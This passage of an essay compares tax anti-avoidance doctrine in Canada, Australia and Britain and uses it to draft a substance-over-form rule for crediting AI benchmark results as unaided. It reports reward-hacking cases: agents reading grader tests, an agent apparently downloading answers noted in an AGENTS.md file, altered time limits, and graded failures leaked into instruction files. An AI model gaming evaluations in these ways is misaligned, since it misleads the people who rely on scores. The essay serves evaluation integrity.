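3. Under their agreement, the company could not issue shares, pay dividends or pursue any other business without Matco's consent. Matco promised the parent a minimum payment for its remaining shares, but could withhold it if the parent rejected the business that Matco found.
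4. Matco found an investment manager, who used the company to raise $100 million from the public and invest it in corporate debt.

The company then deducted nearly $65 million of its old losses and other tax attributes from the income of its new business. The planning was careful. Matco's managing director had bought 100 shares through his own company, partly so that the agreement would not count as one between all the shareholders. An agreement of that kind could have given Matco legal control.

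The Supreme Court examined the text, context and history of the restriction on losses to find the reason for it. The restriction's wording referred to both who controlled the company and what business it did, which suggested that Parliament cared about continuity. The wider tax code taxes each person on their own earnings, so a company with new owners and a new business is in effect a different taxpayer. Historical records showed that Parliament had wanted to stop people from buying and selling companies with losses. The Court concluded that the rule existed to stop unrelated buyers from using a company's old losses to shelter income from a different business.

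They then compared the outcome with that aim. The company's assets, debts, shareholders and business had all changed, and only the tax attributes connected it to its past. The court denied the deductions by seven votes to one.

Justice Suzanne Côté dissented. She thought Parliament had probably left the gap that Matco used on purpose, because it had chosen a precise test of legal control and the gap was easy to foresee. On her reading, the rule was meant to restrict losses only when legal control changed hands, so the scheme did not defeat the rule's purpose.

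The disagreement was about how broadly to describe the rule's purpose. The company wins if the purpose is to restrict losses when legal control changes, but loses if it is to stop outsiders from using another company's losses. The majority tried to limit judges' freedom by requiring them to separate why a rule exists from how it works. They said Parliament chose the legal test because it gives certainty in ordinary deals, most of which have nothing to do with avoiding tax. That is a good reason not to treat the test as a full statement of Parliament's aim. Côté's objection still has force, since a planner who reads a precise rule cannot be sure how broadly a court will later describe the reason for it.

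### What Canada changed in 2024

Canada's Parliament made its general anti-avoidance rule stricter in 2024. Under the amended section 245 of the *Income Tax Act*, a transaction passes the purpose test only if obtaining the tax benefit was "not one of the main purposes". If a company reorganises mainly to cut costs but also has a substantial tax motive, the inquiry could have stopped at the second question under the old law, but may now have to go on to the third.

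The amendments also added a rule that a significant lack of economic substance in a transaction "tends to indicate" abuse. The listed signs of such a lack include a circular flow of money that leaves the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss almost unchanged, an expected tax benefit larger than the expected non-tax return, and an almost entirely tax-driven purpose. Canada Trustco's deal had some of these features, so the company would have more difficulty defending it today, though it could still argue that Parliament wanted buyers to deduct the price they paid. A commentator in Canadian Accountant complained that the drafters had not defined "economic substance".

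These signs cannot be conclusive, because the clean-energy plant described earlier would show two of the three. But under the same section, the GAAR should not stop people from obtaining benefits "contemplated by Parliament", which would protect a credit like the plant's.

Taxpayers who did not disclose the transaction to the authorities now face a penalty of 25% of the extra tax. They can avoid it if they reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an almost identical transaction.

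### Australia's comparison with what would have happened

Australia's general rule, Part IVA of its 1936 income tax statute, has no separate test of abuse. It applies if someone entered into a scheme with the dominant purpose of obtaining a tax benefit, judged from the objective facts. The first step, finding the tax benefit, is therefore much more important. A court compares the tax under the scheme with the tax under a counterfactual, which is what would have happened, or might reasonably have happened, without the scheme.

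Suppose a company uses a scheme to sell a building and avoids the $1 million in tax due on an ordinary sale. It saved $1 million if it would otherwise have sold the building in the usual way, but nothing if it would have kept the building and owed no tax. An ordinary sale most resembles what the company did, but keeping the building may have been more likely.

Australia amended this part of the law in 2013, and lawyers disagree about whether courts should now look for the most likely alternative or a commercially similar one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The fight about the 2013 Part IVA amendments* criticises judges who treated the two as the same. The tax office's lawyers argued in the PepsiCo litigation that courts no longer have to predict what would have happened and need only find "a reasonable alternative".

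The High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025) shows how hard the comparison can be. PepsiCo and a related American company let Schweppes Australia bottle and sell drinks such as Pepsi and Gatorade. Schweppes bought the concentrate from an Australian company in the PepsiCo group. The contracts also gave Schweppes the right to use the brands but did not require it to pay a royalty.

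Royalties paid to foreign companies are subject to a withholding tax. The Commissioner of Taxation argued that part of the price of the concentrate was really a royalty. If that failed, he wanted to charge diverted profits tax, a Part IVA tax aimed at schemes with a principal purpose of avoiding tax. For this second argument, he needed a reasonable alternative in which Schweppes paid a royalty.

All seven judges rejected the withholding tax, because Schweppes had paid the Australian seller and no royalty had reached the American companies. They split four to three in PepsiCo's favour on the diverted profits tax. The majority held that Schweppes had paid for concentrate only and that PepsiCo had not obtained a tax benefit. According to *High Court confirms no royalty withholding tax and no diverted profits tax* (Pasialis and Wang, 2025), the Commissioner's case failed because there was no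 reasonable alternative to compare with the actual deal.

The choice of alternative is difficult because PepsiCo never sold concentrate for its branded drinks without also licensing the brand. If the price covered both, a contract with a separate royalty would be the same bargain, labelled more accurately. If the price was fair for the concentrate alone, a royalty would have changed the bargain, because either Schweppes would have paid more in total or PepsiCo would have charged less than a fair price for the concentrate. EY's *ATO releases Decision Impact Statement on High Court PepsiCo decision* (2026) reports that the tax office, in explaining why it lost, acknowledged that the companies were unrelated, the price was not disproportionately high, and the arrangement was standard in the industry, all of which favour the majority.

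The lower courts had also been divided. The trial judge would have imposed the diverted profits tax, as would one of the three judges on the first appeal. Counting the High Court, six judges decided against the tax and five for it, though nobody disputed the trial judge's main findings of fact.

A court cannot repeat the events with one thing changed, as an evaluator running an ablation can, so nobody can find out whether PepsiCo's 2009 contracts would otherwise have included a royalty. The answer also depends on how much detail a court includes when it describes the scheme. DLA Piper (2026) points out that a more detailed description reveals more differences between the scheme and any proposed alternative, which makes the alternative look less reasonable.

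The taxpayer bears the burden of proof on this comparison. The tax office maintains that the taxpayer must show that no reasonable alternative existed, not just discredit the alternatives the Commissioner suggests. EY reports that the office also considers it unsettled whether there can be several reasonable alternatives, and whether a taxpayer wins by proving one with no tax benefit. In the building example, keeping the building and selling it might both be reasonable, so the second question could decide the case.

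### Britain's "double reasonableness" test

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, enacted in 2013, covers an arrangement if a tax advantage was one of its main purposes. That test is easy to satisfy, but the threshold for abuse is much higher. An arrangement is abusive only if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax rules, as quoted in Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour*.

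Because the British test uses the word "reasonable" twice, HMRC, the tax authority, has to show that no reasonable view would support a scheme. Suppose a judge thinks a scheme is unreasonable but accepts that a sensible, well-informed person could disagree. The taxpayer would lose under a single test of reasonableness but wins under the British test.

An independent advisory panel helps apply this standard. ICAS's *Dirty dozen* explains that three members consider each case and normally give an opinion within 60 days of receiving the material. HMRC generally cannot use the rule until the panel has considered the arrangement or an equivalent one. The panel can find that the arrangement was reasonable, that it was not, or that there is too little information to decide. A court must take the opinion into account but may disagree with it, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have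 gone to the GAAR panel*.

The panel's first case, in 2017, concerned a company that rewarded employees with gold bullion. Pinsent Masons' *GAAR advisory panel backs HMRC in first independent opinion* reports that the panel called the arrangements "abnormal" and found them unreasonable. A Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *General Anti-abuse Rule Advisory Panel* records twelve published opinions since 2013, all in HMRC's favour.

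That record does not prove that the panel favours HMRC or that the threshold is low. HMRC chooses which cases to refer and has good reason to start with the most abusive. The cases are also not fully independent, because the second and third opinions concerned schemes very similar to the first. Even if all twelve were independent and taxpayers had a one-in-five chance of winning each, HMRC would win all twelve about 7% of the time (0.8¹²).

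The undated Treasury answer may also be out of date. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* mentions an opinion on when certain arrangements for repaying a loan to a company's owner "may not be abusive", so HMRC's perfect record may have ended.

### The lower threshold in tax treaties

Many tax treaties contain a principal purpose test, which is much easier for tax authorities to satisfy. A country can refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. Suppose an investor sets up a holding company abroad, partly to be near its business partners and partly to pay less tax under that country's treaty. The tax motive is enough to trigger the test, even if the business reason is genuine. The investor then has to establish that granting the benefit would fit the object and purpose of the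 relevant treaty provisions.

### Taxing the arrangement as what it was

When these rules apply, the tax authority usually recharacterises the arrangement, computing the tax based on its substance. Canada's section 245 lets the authorities disallow a deduction, assign income to a different person, or treat a payment as a different kind of payment. American officials treated Evelyn Gregory in much the same way without a general anti-avoidance rule.

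Recharacterisation changes the tax result but leaves the underlying contracts in force. In Canada, the adjustment must be reasonable and serve to deny the tax benefit, so any punishment has to come from a separate penalty. Sometimes the authority need only remove a deduction, as in *Deans Knight*. In other cases it must decide what the arrangement really was, which can be difficult in the same way as choosing an alternative for PepsiCo.

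Adjusting one person's tax can require adjusting someone else's. Suppose a father uses a scheme to shift income to his daughter, who pays $5,000 in tax on it. If the authorities treat the income as his and charge him $20,000, the family will have paid $25,000 on the same money. Canadian law gives the daughter 180 days from the notice of her father's assessment to ask for a matching correction, which would bring the family's total down to $20,000.

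The four tests combine these elements differently:

| Test | Trigger | Whose purpose counts | Baseline | Burden of proof | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's GAAR | Tax benefit was one of the main purposes, and the result was abusive | The taxpayer's at the second step, Parliament's at the third | Tax otherwise due, with an alternative arrangement if needed | Taxpayer on benefit and purpose, government on abuse | Authority denies the benefit and may recharacterise payments |
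| Australia's Part IVA | Tax benefit was the dominant purpose | That of anyone who entered into or carried out the scheme | What would or might reasonably have happened without the scheme | Taxpayer | Authority cancels the benefit |
| Britain's 2013 rule | Tax advantage was one of the main purposes, and nobody could reasonably think the arrangement reasonable | The arrangement's, then that of the tax rules | No prescribed alternative | HMRC | Authority makes just and reasonable adjustments |
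| Principal purpose test | Treaty benefit was one of the principal purposes | The arrangement's, then that of the treaty provisions | Tax due without the treaty benefit | Authority on the arrangement's purpose, taxpayer on the treaty's | Authority refuses the benefit |

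## A substance-over-form rule for unaided performance, tried on real cases

The parts of a GAAR have rough equivalents in an AI evaluation, and an evaluator can combine them into a rule for deciding whether a result is unaided. Nobody seems to have proposed such a rule before, and no leaderboard has tried the one drafted here. The closest earlier work is *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which predicts how companies will respond to the EU's AI Act. It uses the legal term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and benefits the company. It is about how companies get around regulation, whereas an evaluator has to decide who deserves credit for a score.

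Evaluators already judge some cases by purpose, without drawing on tax law. NIST's definition of solution contamination depends partly on what information the evaluator intended the agent to have. Terminal-Bench describes reward hacking as solving a task "without demonstrating the capability the task was intended to measure". Neither definition covers how to treat help that passes through several programs before reaching the agent, or an aid that supplies only part of the ability. Tax lawyers have spent decades on similar problems.

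### Translating the tax tests

| In tax law | In an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Tax advantage | Credit for autonomy, such as a higher score or the right to call the result the agent's own |
| Arrangement or series of transactions | The aid, and the route by which its content reached the agent |
| Purpose of the statute | The written claim, especially the ability it credits to the agent |
| What would have happened otherwise | A run without the aid |
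| Genuine purpose besides saving tax | Whether people with no interest in the benchmark would want the aid |
| Recharacterisation | Reporting the result as that of the model plus its help |

The rule applies only when somebody presents a result as the agent's own. It does not cover a mathematician who reports a proof as joint work with a model, because the mathematician has not claimed any credit for autonomy.

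The written claim plays the role that the statute's purpose plays in tax law, and it is most useful when it breaks the ability into parts. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four: exploring the game, working out how it behaves, deciding what the goal is, and planning and carrying out the moves. An evaluator can check each aid against such a list. For example, Reki's fixed rules for clicking relate to exploration, and a route-finder relates to planning.

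An evaluator can usually run the agent without the aid, but first has to decide what counts as unaided. The original ARC-AGI-3 harness, which erased the model's reasoning after every move, is a poor baseline for a first-contact claim, which rests on the assumption that a player can remember its own plans.

A business purpose can help a taxpayer defend a scheme. The nearest equivalent here is whether people with no interest in the benchmark would want the aid. François Chollet drew a similar line in response to OpenAI's higher ARC-AGI-3 score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and any that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to all of a company's software customers. Outsiders can check most of this from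 product documentation, without having to establish the developer's intent.

The step transaction doctrine helps with chains of steps. For example, the coding agent described earlier reads graded failures and writes an instruction file for the next attempt. Each step looks harmless by itself, but together they carry test results to the agent taking the test.

The binding commitment test would miss this chain, since nobody told the coding agent to pass on any answers. The end result test would catch it only if somebody had planned the leak. The mutual interdependence test works better, because a file warning against an earlier wrong answer could not have been written without the earlier grade. An evaluator can get the same result more simply by tracing each fact in the file to its source. A fact that came from the graded results still counts as coming from them, however many programs handled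 it on the way. Canada's statute has a similar reach, covering a benefit that results "directly or indirectly" from a transaction or from a series that includes it (Justice Canada, 2010).

The evaluator can stop tracing a result's sources at the boundary of the system named in the claim. Without a stopping point, every result would lead back to the people who wrote the training text. When the claim is about a trained model, the training is usually taken as given, and when it is about a system that learns from failure, the system includes the program that writes the file. The grades come from outside the system in both cases, so the evaluator still has to account for them.

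### The draft rule

> An evaluator may call a result unaided only if no aid that affected it supplied the ability the written claim credits to the agent. Help that passed through several people, programs or files counts as one aid. If people with no interest in the benchmark would want the aid, a critic has to show that it supplied the ability; otherwise, the evaluator has to show that it did not. If an aid did supply the ability, the result should be reported as the work of the model plus the aid.

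To apply the rule, the evaluator answers these questions in order:

1. **Claim:** Which ability does the claim credit, and to which system? If the headline promises more than the claim, or nobody wrote a claim, use what an ordinary reader would take from the headline.
2. **Route:** Where did the content of the aid come from? Follow it back through every file, program and person.
3. **Difference:** What happens without the aid? If the result holds up, report the run without the aid and stop.
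4. **Outside use:** Would people with no interest in the benchmark want this aid, with this content?
5. **Ability:** Did the aid supply any of the ability in the claim, or did it only let the agent use what it had worked out itself?
6. **Report:** If it supplied some of the ability, what did the model achieve with the help, and what did it achieve alone?

Outside use only determines who loses if nobody can answer the ability question. Canadian courts similarly divide the burden of proof according to who is better placed to know the facts. An evaluator has the logs and can rerun the agent, so the evaluator should always have to establish the route and the difference. But making the evaluator disprove every theory about an ordinary product feature would be unfair, so the burden moves to the critic there.

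The remedy should remove only the unearned credit. Under Canada's statute, as published by Justice Canada, the authorities deny a tax benefit by adjusting the taxpayer's position "as is reasonable in the circumstances". When two of five Olympiad solutions depend on hints, an evaluator can report three problems solved alone, worth 21 points, and two solved after a person chose the method, worth 14, which is more informative than withdrawing all 35 points. If a person supplied the finished answer, the attempt should score zero because there is nothing left to credit to the model.

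ARC Prize used this remedy, though not in legal terms, when it treated the results GPT-6 Astra got with a code tool as the joint work of the model and its tools.

### Where the analogy fails

Tax avoidance is usually deliberate, but a lot of strategy leakage is accidental. QuantFlow said that it uploaded the test files for its agent, Pilot, by mistake, and nobody meant to leave a Cybench solution in a configuration file. A rule that depended on the helper's purpose would excuse both cases. If a court applying Canada's GAAR believed QuantFlow, it would stop at the second question, because the company had not uploaded the files to gain an advantage, and would never consider whether the score should count.

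The *Ramsay* approach avoids this problem because, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Hurstwood*, the result depends only on what the rule is meant to cover and what actually happened. A Terminal-Bench score is meant to cover tasks that an agent completes without seeing the grader's tests, so the runs in which Pilot's agent read those tests do not count, whatever QuantFlow intended.

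British judges have also used this approach where nobody was avoiding tax. Tax Journal's *Balhousie purposive construction* reports a value added tax dispute in which Lord Briggs thought it "nothing to the point" that the case did not involve avoidance. He regarded purposive reading as a general principle for interpreting statutes. The draft rule therefore ignores the helper's motive. Organisers can still consider motive when they choose a penalty, as Terminal-Bench's organisers did when they invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

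A second difficulty is that many benchmarks provide little more than a set of tasks and a score, with no statement of purpose to interpret. ARC Prize's published testing policy is unusually clear. It aims to prevent any test-taker, human or AI, from benefiting from additional "information, context, strategy, or answers". Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) gives its leaderboard several purposes: to showcase what agents can do, to give developers credibility, and to help users choose an agent. These purposes can conflict, since a memory of past solutions might make an agent more worth buying but make its score worse evidence of what it can do on a new problem.

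Relying on the written claim avoids having to guess the benchmark's purpose. But unlike a taxpayer, who does not write the statute, an evaluator writes the claim and could keep narrowing it until every aid was acceptable. "This agent passes these 89 tasks when it has notes from earlier attempts" might be true, but it is misleading under the headline "Our agent leads at command-line work". The draft rule therefore uses the headline whenever it is broader than the claim. The risk of narrowing is also another reason to date the claim before the run.

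A benchmark's rules also bind only those who choose to take part, unlike a statute, which binds even people who disagree with it or have never read it. In 2025 OpenBlock changed the time limits in its first Terminal-Bench entry, then said it had not known that this was cheating. The organisers clarified the rule and asked for a new run. Terminal-Bench reported on 10 September that OpenBlock had resubmitted its agent, OB-1, with the correct limits and that the agent was back in first place. The rerun showed that the agent's rank did not depend on the altered limits. But this remedy worked because OpenBlock wanted to stay on the leaderboard, and nobody can require a company to rerun a test if it publishes the score only on its own website.

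The last failure concerns aids with an obvious everyday use. A calculator is useful to almost everyone, but it would still spoil a test of mental arithmetic. Similarly, the ability to run code is standard in products for programmers, but it can take over much of the route planning in a maze game. Strands Agents attributed its 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 to a harness already in everyday use. Even if every customer had that harness, the score would not show that Opus 5 could plan the same routes without running code. Chollet's distinction between general and custom-made aids is therefore a good guide to which aids are suspicious, but a general aid can still supply the ability that the model is claimed to have.

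### Eight verdicts

The table applies the questions to eight cases, each with the claim readers would most likely make from the result. The words in brackets show whether the case is easy, two of the tests disagree, or another reasonable claim would change the verdict.

| Case | Claim about the agent | Route | Without the aid | Wanted elsewhere? | Supplied the ability? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
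| ARC replay harness | Can play unfamiliar games | A person's recorded moves | Cannot play | Not as a player | Yes, all of it | Aided (easy) |
| ForgeCode's AGENTS.md, nine confirmed runs | Can do command-line tasks | Disputed, probably earlier graded runs | Not tested | The file, but not the answers | Yes | No credit (easy) |
| Retained reasoning | Can play unfamiliar games | The model's own thinking | 13.3% instead of 38.3%, with compaction also removed | Yes | No | Unaided (tests disagree) |
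| Boulder-puzzle helper | Can finish Pokémon Blue alone | The developer's diagnosis and Gemini's reasoning | Solved two of four puzzles in one area | Not in this form | Not settled | Aided, on the burden of proof (tests disagree) |
| "Try induction" | Can reach Olympiad gold alone | People who chose the method | Solved later at higher cost | The advice, but not the choice | Yes, the choice of method | First result aided, rerun unaided (tests disagree) |
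| Duke harness | Opus 4.6 can play unfamiliar games | Researchers who had studied three games | 0.0% instead of 97.1% on TR87 | Partly | Probably some of it | Aided (depends on the claim) |
| Pokémon map | Can plan its way through a long game | Game memory, for places Gemini had explored | Not tested | Partly | No | Unaided (depends on the claim) |
| Lift Key hint | Finished the first run alone | The developer | Not tested | No | Yes, for one step | Aided (depends on the claim) |

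### The easy cases

The replay harness fails every test. No one else would want to use a recording of the moves as a player. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation's own engineers replay recordings, but they do so to test that a game behaves the same way each time. An honest report of the harness's result would be "a person's moves, replayed, score 100%".

ForgeCode's file shows why the outside-use question has to cover an aid's content as well as its type. Programmers widely use AGENTS.md files, so asking only about the type of file would have shifted the burden to the critics, but a note that the expected answer is GritLM-7B is useless outside the benchmark.

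The dispute over where ForgeCode's answers came from does not affect the score for those nine runs. If the harness supplied the answers, the agent had help with what the benchmark tests. If the agent downloaded them, as Terminal-Bench believes, no person aided it, so the draft rule does not apply, but the run still scores zero under the organisers' rule on reward hacking. The dispute does affect the other 101 passing runs that mentioned the file or guidelines. If the auditors are right, ForgeCode would have to show what each file contained before claiming those passes as unaided.

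### When the tests disagree

A test based only on the size of the effect would count retained reasoning as a major aid, because OpenAI's score nearly tripled when it turned on both retained reasoning and compaction. Under the ability test, retained reasoning is not an aid, because the retained text contains only what the model worked out during the game. The ability test should take precedence, since something can greatly affect a score without supplying the solution, as food and sleep do for a human player.

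The verdict also affects comparisons with people. ARC Prize reports that Astra, with its reasoning retained, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. People also carry their thoughts from one move to the next, so retained reasoning does not make that comparison unfair. The Standard harness additionally tests whether the model can choose what to record, since it leaves the model "responsible for deciding what to preserve in its visible notes". If a claim credits the model with choosing what to write down, retained reasoning supplies part of that ability, and the Standard score is the right one to use.

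The outside-use and ability tests give different results for the boulder-puzzle helper. A separate planner is a common feature of agents, but few people would want one that specialises in pushing boulders, so the evaluator has the burden of proof. However, the helper was only another copy of Gemini, and Gemini could sometimes solve these puzzles without it, which is good evidence that a person did not supply the ability to solve them.

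The claim in the table is larger, however. To finish a long game alone, a player has to notice that its approach is failing and find a better one. At Victory Road, the developer did this by recognising that Gemini needed a specialist. Gemini might have got through eventually, but nobody repeated that part of the game without the helper, and the helper was already available when the second run began. Because the burden of proof is on the evaluator, the result counts as aided without that evidence. An accurate description would be "Gemini with a puzzle helper that its developer decided to add". Someone could test fairly easily whether Gemini needed the helper by saving the game at the entrance to Victory Road and playing on from there twenty times with the helper and twenty times without it.

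The dispute over the "try induction" hint is about what a successful rerun without it proves. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) argue that because Gemini later solved both problems without the hints, the hints "improve efficiency rather than enabling a fundamentally new capability". If the only test were whether Gemini would have solved the problems without the hints, they would be right to treat the first result as unaided too.

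It helps to look at what the hint left for Gemini to do. Problem 1 concerns a triangle of dots with *n* dots along each side, which *n* straight lines have to cover. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the contestant has to find every possible number of sunny lines. An inductive proof can go like this:

1. Check the triangle with three dots on each side. It allows 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines.
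2. For a larger triangle, count the dots around the edge. There are 3*n* − 3 of them. A line that does not run along a side can pass through at most two, so *n* such lines could cover at most 2*n*. That is too few when *n* is greater than 3, so at least one line must run along a side.
3. Remove that line and the dots on it. This leaves a triangle one size smaller, with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. The process can continue down to the three-dot triangle.
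4. Adding a line along a side reverses the process, so all three answers also work for every larger triangle.

The hint was to reduce the problem to a smaller triangle. It didn't include the answer or the counting argument in step 2, so Gemini still had to find most of the proof. But choosing a method is part of what an Olympiad tests, and no contestant is told which method to use. In the first run, people chose the method for Gemini, so the result is aided.

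The rerun does not change this, but it makes it much less important, because Huang and Yang can report the hint-free solutions as unaided and no longer need the old ones. Under the draft rule's difference question, the evaluator reports the run without the aid and stops. A hint that saved computation would still matter if someone claimed that Gemini could solve Problem 1 within a certain computation budget, because the hint would supply the efficiency credited to the model. The same would apply on ARC-AGI-3 to a hint that spared the agent some exploratory moves, since the score depends on how few actions the agent takes.

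### When the claim changes the verdict

The Duke harness combined code-based play with whatever strategy its builders had included. ARC Prize describes a later prizewinner, The Duck, as similar. The Duck converts the game state into Python variables so the model can examine the board with code. Programmers would want a code tool like this, but they have no use for advice about ARC-AGI-3 games.

The published scores do not separate these parts, so Opus 4.6 cannot be credited with the whole 97.1% on TR87. The verdict changes if the claim is about Opus and the Duke harness together, on games the harness's builders had not seen, because the builders' general ideas are then part of the system being tested. TR87 is then fair evidence for that system, and BP35 is evidence against it. A claim that the system could handle a completely new kind of problem would still fail, because the researchers had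 prepared it for the kind tested here.

The Pokémon map recorded only places Gemini had already visited and suggested no routes, so for a claim about planning, it is much like retained reasoning. But the harness read each tile's type directly from the game's memory, an advantage most users could never get. A delivery robot, for example, might benefit from a map of the building, but it has to make that map from imperfect cameras and sensors. Gemini's performance would therefore count as aided if the claim were that it could find its way by sight.

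The developer defends the map in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* as a substitute for the mental maps that people build. This is a good reason to provide a map when studying planning, but the same argument counts against the map when comparing Gemini with a human player, who has to keep track of the layout unaided.

The Lift Key hint is the smallest of the eight aids. It defeats the claim in the table but has almost no bearing on whether Gemini can plan and carry out a long game, since it concerned a bug that the game's makers fixed in a later edition, Pokémon Yellow. Disclosing the hint in a sentence beside the result would be enough, and it would be excessive to discard 813 hours of play because of it.

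### Two simpler rules

An evaluator could avoid most of this reasoning by banning every task-specific aid, or by disclosing all aids and letting readers judge the result.

| Case | Ban on task-specific aids | Disclosure without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ARC replay harness | Banned | One sentence tells readers all they need |
| ForgeCode's AGENTS.md | Banned | Failed, because the public account did not mention the answers |
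| Retained reasoning | Allowed | Works well with two labelled scores |
| Boulder-puzzle helper | Banned | Readers can judge, but lack a run without it |
| "Try induction" | Unclear | The paper disclosed it, but its title did not |
| Duke harness | Unclear | Readers need to know which games the builders had studied |
| Pokémon map | Banned | Readers can judge it against their own claim |
| Lift Key hint | Banned | The developer disclosed this hint but omitted another |

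The ban is quick to apply and works even when the claim is poorly written. Terminal-Bench already prohibits submitters from giving their agents task-specific information. The ban gives the same result as the draft rule in five of the eight cases, including both easy ones. It is stricter about the Pokémon map, which it would exclude even from a study of planning, where the map does no harm.

The two unclear cases show that "task-specific" can be read in more than one way. "Try induction" would fit thousands of problems, and only the decision to attach it to Problem 1 was specific. An organiser who checked the wording would allow it, while one who checked how the researchers chose it would ban it. The Duke harness was specific to ARC-AGI-3 but not to TR87. The judges in *Deans Knight* disagreed in the same way about how broadly to describe a rule's purpose.

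A ban can also miss help that contains no information about the task. If an operator types "look again" only after wrong answers, the words themselves contain nothing specific to the task. The route question still catches this help, because a person who knew the answer decided to send the message. Publishing the best of sixteen attempts also supplies no information about the task, but that is a matter of reporting, and the evaluator has to deal with it by counting every run.

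Disclosure doesn't require anyone to agree on what "supplied" means. According to The Decoder, Chollet considered differences between companies' settings acceptable if the evaluator clearly reported the settings and the cost. Disclosure works best when the evaluator can publish two scores under two labels, as ARC Prize does. It works badly when most readers will see only a headline, and it doesn't protect against an aid that the evaluator has hidden or failed to notice.

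It also leaves a leaderboard's organisers with a practical problem. They have to rank entries, but two scores obtained with different help do not belong in the same ranking, even if both evaluators described the help honestly. Separate rankings solve this when there are two common conditions, but they would be useless if each of fifty entries had its own combination of aids.

For a busy leaderboard with one clear purpose, a ban is probably the better rule for admitting entries, since it can exclude the obvious cases before anyone argues about purpose. Evaluators should disclose their aids under any of these rules, because nobody can apply a ban or the draft rule to aids they don't know about. The full set of questions is worth working through when everyone knows what the help was and still disagrees about the credit, as with the induction hint and the boulder-puzzle helper. The questions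 add nothing in the case of the replay harness, which one sentence of disclosure settles.

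## Whether judges would agree, and what would make rulings predictable

The main objection to the draft rule is that a developer may not learn how it applies to her until after she has published a score. Suppose she adds a planning helper to her harness in March, after reading the rule and honestly concluding that the helper only organises the model's own reasoning. In May she spends $20,000 on a run and publishes the score. In July the organisers decide that the helper supplied part of the ability she claimed, and they relabel her result. Nothing she could have read in March would have told her this, whereas a list of banned aids would have quickly answered her question. Her rivals also notice that a well-argued complaint can move an entry down the leaderboard, so they have a reason to dispute every ruling that favours her, and she has the same reason to dispute rulings that favour them.

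Even honest developers have reason to worry about unpredictable rulings. The boulder-puzzle helper was an honest attempt to get Gemini through a cave, but the verdict on it depended on who had the burden of proof.

### What rules and standards cost

In legal terms, a list of banned aids is a set of rules, and a test such as "supplied the ability" is a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving too fast is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, distinguished the two by when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do that before anyone acts when they write a rule, and courts do it afterwards when they apply a standard. A rule therefore costs more to write, while a standard costs more each time somebody applies it or predicts how a judge will apply it. A rule is worth writing if the same question keeps coming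 up.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a benchmark team needs 200 hours to write a detailed rule about helper agents and one hour to apply it to each entry. A standard takes 20 hours to write and ten hours per entry. For *n* entries, the costs are equal when:

200 + *n* = 20 + 10*n*, so *n* = 20

With more than 20 entries, the rule is cheaper. Developers also spend time working out what they may do, even if nobody challenges them, so having many entries favours a rule more strongly than these figures suggest. Rapid change favours a standard, because a rule that is obsolete after six months may not last long enough to cover 20 entries.

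Rules suit several of Terminal-Bench's problems, such as altered time limits, uploaded test files and stored answers, because the benchmark has many entrants and these problems are likely to recur. A helper for boulder puzzles in one Pokémon game may never come up again, so a rule about it isn't worth 200 hours of writing. A question that first needs judgment can later be settled by a rule, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, deciding whether a harness may keep a model's private reasoning required an argument about the benchmark's purpose. Anyone can now apply the foundation's two labelled conditions instead.

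Rules also misclassify cases. ARC Prize normally tests a commercial provider's models for its main leaderboard only if the provider earns more than $10 million a month. It reasons that companies with many paying customers are under pressure to make models that work generally, which should discourage them from fitting a model to the benchmark. The threshold is easy to check, but it can shut out an honest small company, and a large one could still train on puzzles that resemble the test.

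### Why people work around a list

Kaplow's comparison is simplest if the number of cases stays the same whether lawmakers choose a rule or a standard. David Weisbach, a tax scholar, argued in 1999 that in tax the number changes. If a rule treats some rare transaction too generously, advisers will find it and sell it to clients until it is no longer rare. Lawmakers then have to add another rule, which has gaps of its own. A standard can keep the rules simpler, because a court can deal with a rare transaction that no one described in advance.

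Something similar could happen on a leaderboard. If the organisers ban prompts that name a task, an entrant can describe the task without naming it. If they ban that too, the entrant can put the advice in a tool's description. OB-1's disguise was at least as elaborate. Under the draft rule, moving a hint from one file to another wouldn't help the entrant, because the organisers trace the hint to its source.

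Weisbach's argument is weaker for accidental leaks, since someone who uploads a folder by mistake isn't looking for gaps in a list. Evaluators can also change the test, a defence that tax authorities lack. An entrant who has exploited a gap to store the answers to 89 tasks gains little from them on new tasks. Where a team has the resources to create new tasks, doing so will often reduce this kind of gaming more than any wording of the rules could.

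### The critics of general anti-avoidance rules

Critics of GAARs object that people should be able to know the law before they act. In *Canada Trustco*, the Supreme Court of Canada conceded that the line between legitimate and abusive planning is "far from bright", as Investment Executive reported. After the *Copthorne* decision, Donald Bowman, a former chief justice of Canada's Tax Court, called it "unrealistic" to say that the GAAR involves no subjective element or "smell test", according to Canadian Lawyer. If he is right, taxpayers have to predict a judge's instinctive reaction to their plan as well as how the law applies to it.

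Canada's plans to strengthen its GAAR drew more complaints of this kind. The law firm Osler (2022) argued that the changes under consideration were out of proportion to the problem and would undermine certainty. *The general anti-avoidance rule* (Suarez, 2023), a submission for the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, asked for a rule with "reasonably predictable" results so that taxpayers could comply with it. Another complaint is that it is unfair for a tax authority to be able to look past the form of a transaction when the taxpayers who chose that form are usually bound by it.

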